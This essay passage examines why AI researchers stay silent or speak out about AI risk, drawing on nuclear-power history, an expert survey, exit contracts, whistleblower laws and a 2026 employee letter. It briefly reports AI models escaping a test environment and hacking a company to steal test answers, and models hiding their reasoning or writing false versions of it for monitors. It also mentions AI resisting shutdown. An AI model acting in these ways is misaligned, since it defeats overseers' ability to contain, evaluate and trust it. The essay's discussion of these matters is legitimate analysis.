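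Russell's figure measures the whole decline, but accidents explain only part of it, and it is harder to say how much. Reactors take years to build, so many of those that opened in the 1990s reflected decisions made before Chernobyl. Construction starts peaked in 1976 and had fallen by more than half by the early 1980s. American utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected, while borrowing became expensive and construction ran far over budget. Accidents added to the costs, since regulators demanded changes to half-built plants after Three Mile Island.

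Pinker agrees that nuclear power suffered, but he blames fear. In the Future of Life Institute debate, he said that Three Mile Island killed no one, that people at Fukushima died because of a botched evacuation, and that even Chernobyl killed fewer people than fossil fuels kill every day. He thought it a catastrophe that other countries had not built reactors on France's scale, because doing so would have helped with climate change. He feared that talk of existential risk could lead people to abandon AI in the same way.

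Austria is good evidence for Pinker's view. In November 1978, before any of Russell's three accidents, Austrians voted narrowly against switching on a finished nuclear plant. In Italy, by contrast, voters turned against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the last plants closed in 1990.

Russell told Pinker that such voters had a point. The Japanese nuclear industry was sophisticated and cared about safety, and it had failed anyway, so people could reasonably decide not to depend on their engineers' best efforts. But even if Pinker is right that the fear was excessive, silence might not have reduced it. By Russell's account, the industry had been telling people that its plants were perfectly safe. That claim left it badly placed to reassure anyone after an accident.

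Some of the damage has turned out to be reversible. Russell listed Belgium and Italy among the countries that had given up nuclear power or planned to. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's government approved a bill that year to bring nuclear power back. Chernobyl therefore caused a huge setback for the industry in Italy, lasting almost forty years, but not a permanent one.

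### Danger without a Hiroshima

Russell thinks AI researchers have a harder task than nuclear physicists did. The physicists did not need to write books explaining that a critical mass of enriched uranium was dangerous, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown it. Governments then needed little persuading that safety was important in nuclear energy.

The physicists did write books, including *One World or None*, a collection with chapters by Einstein, Szilard and J. Robert Oppenheimer that sold about 100,000 copies in 1946. But its readers already knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, so Russell's main point still holds. He is less convincing about governments, since Hiroshima proved the danger of bombs but not of reactors, and twenty years later the Atomic Energy Commission was withholding its reactor accident estimate.

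AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, so AI researchers have to rely more on argument, and their silence would leave the public with less to go on. They can also exaggerate more easily, because listeners cannot check their predictions against a past disaster. Pinker complains that disaster scenarios are easy to imagine when nobody has to attach a probability to them.

Smaller failures could supply some of the missing evidence. Bhardwaj mentions an AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and some people now predict an AI Chernobyl. The accident near Leningrad in 1975 and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 could have been similar warnings, but the operators who most needed this information did not have it.

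### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose that someone cares only about the field of AI and wants to know whether silence is good for it. Let q be the chance that public talk of risk causes a loss of funding, L1. Let p0 be the chance of an accident that costs the field L2 if researchers keep quiet, and p1 the lower chance if they talk. Silence serves the field only if

q × L1 > (p0 − p1) × L2

In an invented example, talking about risk has a 20 percent chance of costing the field 10 units of funding, so its expected cost is 2 units. An accident would cost 90 units, and talking lowers its chance from 10 percent to 7 percent. That saves 2.7 units on average, so the field does better by talking. If talking lowered the chance only to 8 percent, it would save 1.8 units, and the field would do better by keeping quiet.

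A one-percentage-point difference reverses the answer, and nobody can estimate so precisely how much talking about risk affects accidents. Atkinson therefore cannot be confident that silence protects the field, nor can Russell confidently rule this out on these grounds alone.

But the calculation leaves out harm to everyone outside the field. Suppose the accident would also do 900 units of harm to other people, again an invented number. Even the smaller reduction in risk is then worth 19.8 units, about ten times the expected loss of funding. Other people would also lose something if a funding cut delayed useful AI, the kind of loss that worries Pinker. Silence would be the better choice again only if that loss were about nine times as large as the field's own.

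Each researcher can have a selfish reason to keep quiet even when the field would be better off if they all spoke. Someone who speaks out may lose a grant or a job, but one voice among thousands lowers the risk very little, and the whole field and everyone outside it share that benefit.

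## Who speaks about AI risk and who stays quiet

Some researchers have kept quiet about AI risk because the subject was embarrassing, rather than because they feared losing a job or a grant. Around 2022, someone who had worked at a large technology company's AI lab described trying to raise the larger dangers with colleagues there. Doing so was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues found it distracting, and slightly rude because it implied that work they cared about might do harm. It also marked the speaker as part of an odd internet subculture. The same sort of colleague would happily protest about pay or hiring, so they did not avoid moral questions in general.

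Others writing at the time blamed the AI winters for researchers' silence about risk. After two collapses, anyone who predicted human-level AI sounded like the people whose promises had ruined the field. Researchers could hardly warn about such a machine if predicting it would damage their reputations.

These are anecdotes, mostly from people who were already worried about AI and frustrated that others weren't. They describe a few workplaces before ChatGPT and before company heads began signing statements about extinction. The lunch companions wanted to talk about something else, but nobody in the anecdotes mentions protecting the field's funding, the reason for silence that Russell argues against in his book.

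### Silence or unfamiliarity?

Many experts may also not know the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). They were about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

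Of these experts, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent thought safety work often wastes time. Yet 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, though it is the general idea behind Russell's warning that a machine may resist being switched off. Experts who were familiar with safety concepts also tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

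Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which would account for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Worrying about AI may also lead people to learn the vocabulary, rather than the other way round. Field then gave participants a short passage to read. They responded best to the one by Russell, but none of the passages clearly changed people's minds. If unfamiliarity were the only cause of scepticism, the reading should have had more effect, although five minutes may be too short to teach people much.

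The survey supports unfamiliarity as one explanation for doubt. It doesn't show whether people who do see a danger keep it to themselves, because Field did not ask. Three-quarters of respondents said anonymously that researchers should be concerned, so someone who stays quiet for fear of scorn may be overestimating it. But people already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply, so the true share could be much lower.

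### Contracts and the right to warn

Exit agreements, rather than embarrassment or ignorance, explain why people who had left OpenAI said so little about it. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Those who signed could not even mention that the agreement existed. Such a non-disparagement term goes further than ordinary confidentiality, which covers particular secrets, because it forbids criticism even when every fact in it is public.

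Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from the promise.

The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn". Broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* (2024). They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to block criticism about risk. According to a passage of the letter quoted by The Hill, existing whistleblower protections were of little help because they "focus on illegal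 activity" and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories said little about what they had seen. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found their charges thin and noted that the agreements could be why. This puts whistleblowers in a difficult position, since they have to leave out details to comply with the contract, and the public then discounts the warning because it lacks them. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and it set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

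California partly addressed the letter's complaint with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of these models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The danger need not involve a crime. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

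Those protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so they may not cover an ordinary engineer who happens to discover a problem. They apply to reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not to reports to newspapers. Atkinson, who wanted researchers to work on safety without alarming the press, could probably accept SB 53.

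US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law, and to stop companies from making them waive that protection. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act, but this doesn't help someone who reports a risk that no rule covers.

### From one sentence to a thousand signatures

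Concern for an employer can keep people quiet even when no contract requires it. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this would affect the company. Later that month he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A few years earlier, a Financial Times column reprinted in the NZ Herald had called Russell "something of an outlier" for sounding such alarms.

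Later statements drew far more signatures. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement, counted over 50,000 signatories to the call, including five Nobel laureates.

The largest statement from inside the companies followed an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI could not have kept this quiet for long, because Hugging Face had already caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster progress, said he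 had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had made OpenAI pause its own training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and the number of signatures passed 1,200 within about a day.

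*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatories at the end of the first day, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. The anonymous signatories included people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies endorsed the letter, so fear of the employer can't be the only reason for withholding a name. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse or keep their options open for the next job.

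By that evening, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed the open letter, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces these rough figures, from a count based on LinkedIn, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026). The staff totals include sales staff and recruiters, and many of those who did not sign will have disagreed with the letter or not yet seen it, so it would be wrong to treat them as silenced.

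The 2026 letter is also less blunt than the 2023 statement. It warns that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but never mentions extinction. Soares, who appeared in the 2015 debate with Atkinson, complained of "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately, and the engineers would look bad if their joint statement opened by praising the commute. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought it a good compromise, because a more explicit letter would have had fewer and less important signatories.

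He is probably right about the signatures. But the bargain means that readers can't tell how many of the 1,200 signatories fear human extinction and how many are thinking of more hacking. In 2015, Atkinson advised talking about safety without mentioning human extinction. The drafters ended up following some of that advice, for different reasons.

### Amodei, Sacks and the price of a warning

In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He also remarked that telling the public about risks had got Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

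In November, Amodei proposed provisions for a law, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people choose to build and govern AI.

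David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. This could be true of parts of the plan, since an audit that Anthropic can easily afford might ruin a small rival. But the waiting period and the power to block training would fall first on the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Congress can examine each proposal this way without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

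Sacks had also said in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). That week he suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). Coxon had signed the July letter. Resigning used to be about the best proof of sincerity a researcher could offer. If officials treat even a resignation as a company manoeuvre, people inside the industry have one more reason to doubt that speaking is worth the trouble.

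Some politicians took the warnings seriously. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI called models' recent misbehaviour "a warning shot to us all". They asked AI companies to work together on pacing development until safety caught up, whereas Atkinson had predicted that frightened policymakers would cut research budgets.

Amodei has suffered little so far for speaking about AI risk. Kennedy (2026) writes in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that investors "piled in anyway" when Anthropic sold shares to the public. But hardly anyone is in a position to fire a chief executive for speaking, and a junior researcher lacks that protection.

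### What company heads say in private

Russell reports that company heads are more candid about AI risk in private. At a summit in New Delhi early in 2026, he said that nearly all the leading ones had admitted an enormous risk to humanity, and that privately they would say, "I wish I could stop." Only Amodei had said so publicly, he told NDTV in *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* (2026). Another company head, whom Russell did not name, had told him that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case because it would get governments to regulate.

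Russell explained the reasoning more fully that summer, on a podcast described in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (2026). The unnamed head expected that governments would not intervene until such a disaster happened. If it never did, they would still not have intervened by the time something much larger and perhaps irreversible happened.

This is hearsay from one person, and there are reasons to be careful with it. Since about the time of his book, Russell had feared that people might need a Chernobyl-scale tragedy before they took the problem of controlling AI seriously, so he was likely to remember a remark that agreed with him. He also sometimes paraphrases loosely. On the same podcast, he said that people in the companies admit they are "not really even working on" the control problem. Taken literally, this is false, because OpenAI and Anthropic both employ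 teams that work on it.

Part of what Russell reported company heads saying in confidence has since become public. By the summer, he could point out that both Amodei and Hassabis had said they wanted to stop if everyone else would. Several heads had acknowledged the danger in 2023, but they had not said openly that they would rather not be doing this work and felt they had no choice. According to Russell, a head who stopped alone would lose the company's investors and then the job, and rivals would carry on.

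That makes the unnamed head's discretion understandable, but it is hard to defend. Someone who runs a leading AI company and thinks governments will wait for a catastrophe before acting could say so on the record, and this might be one of the few things that would make them act before one happens.

Hinton, who no longer has an employer to consider, says much the same thing openly. He told the Guardian in November 2026, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He imagines an AI-powered attack on the energy supply, not necessarily a nuclear accident, that takes down power grids or the financial system for an extended period. He thinks we could recover from it. If nothing of the kind happens by the end of 2027, Hinton will have been wrong about the timing, and people who dislike warnings will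 cite his mistake.

He may also be too hopeful about how much people would learn from such a disaster. The operators at Chernobyl learned very little from the 1975 accident near Leningrad, because officials blamed the wrong cause.

### What employees know

By late 2026 the public had heard many general warnings but knew far less about the particular models that worried the people working on them. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

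The critics were all anonymous, and Mills's sources disagreed about whether the problem was fixable. The companies did not dismiss the worry. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Outsiders cannot check any of this. Anonymous employees supply the specifics about a danger that the leaders discuss in general terms.

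People tend to put their names to warnings about AI risk after they have left their employers. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that OpenAI's former safety lead argued for regulating AI like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" before each release. Hinton had also waited until he left Google to speak out. This is a problem because in AI, a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months.

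### Withholding the details

Some silence about AI is justified. A company that discovers its model can help design a dangerous virus should disclose that but keep the design secret. Researchers who look for flaws in software follow a similar practice called coordinated disclosure. They first tell the maker privately, then allow time for a repair, often ninety days, before publishing the details.

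Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, would be a harder case. Suppose a company's model found a weakness in a widely used encryption method. The company could announce the weakness and restrict access to the details, but nobody could repair the method in ninety days. Replacing it could take years, because banks, phones and governments would all have to switch.

Secrecy would only gain time, since another company's model might find the same weakness, and the time would be useful only if somebody was building a replacement. The people designing the replacement would therefore need to see the findings long before the public did. Independent cryptographers would also need to see them, to check any claim by the company that there was no immediate threat.

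Disclosing a danger can give away useful information even when the details are withheld. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, which was useful to know even without the design. Similarly, an announcement that AI had found a weakness in encryption would encourage attackers to look for it with their own AI. The announcement still seems worth making, because banks and governments would otherwise have no reason to start preparing.

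Russell argues against hiding that a danger exists. Nobody will fund work to reduce a risk they have not heard of, but a legislature can fund better cryptography without seeing a working attack. His arguments therefore allow Szilard's kind of secrecy about methods. They also do little about the awkward lunches of 2022, where there was no argument to refute.

Anthropic and OpenAI would find it harder to justify silence about their unreleased models. Reading that a model wrote a false account of its own reasoning would not help a criminal. A company might keep such results private for commercial reasons, or because it worried about how they would look, but it could not defend the secrecy as a way of protecting the public. Regulators and outside researchers need these results to judge whether the safety work is succeeding, so Russell's arguments apply in full here.
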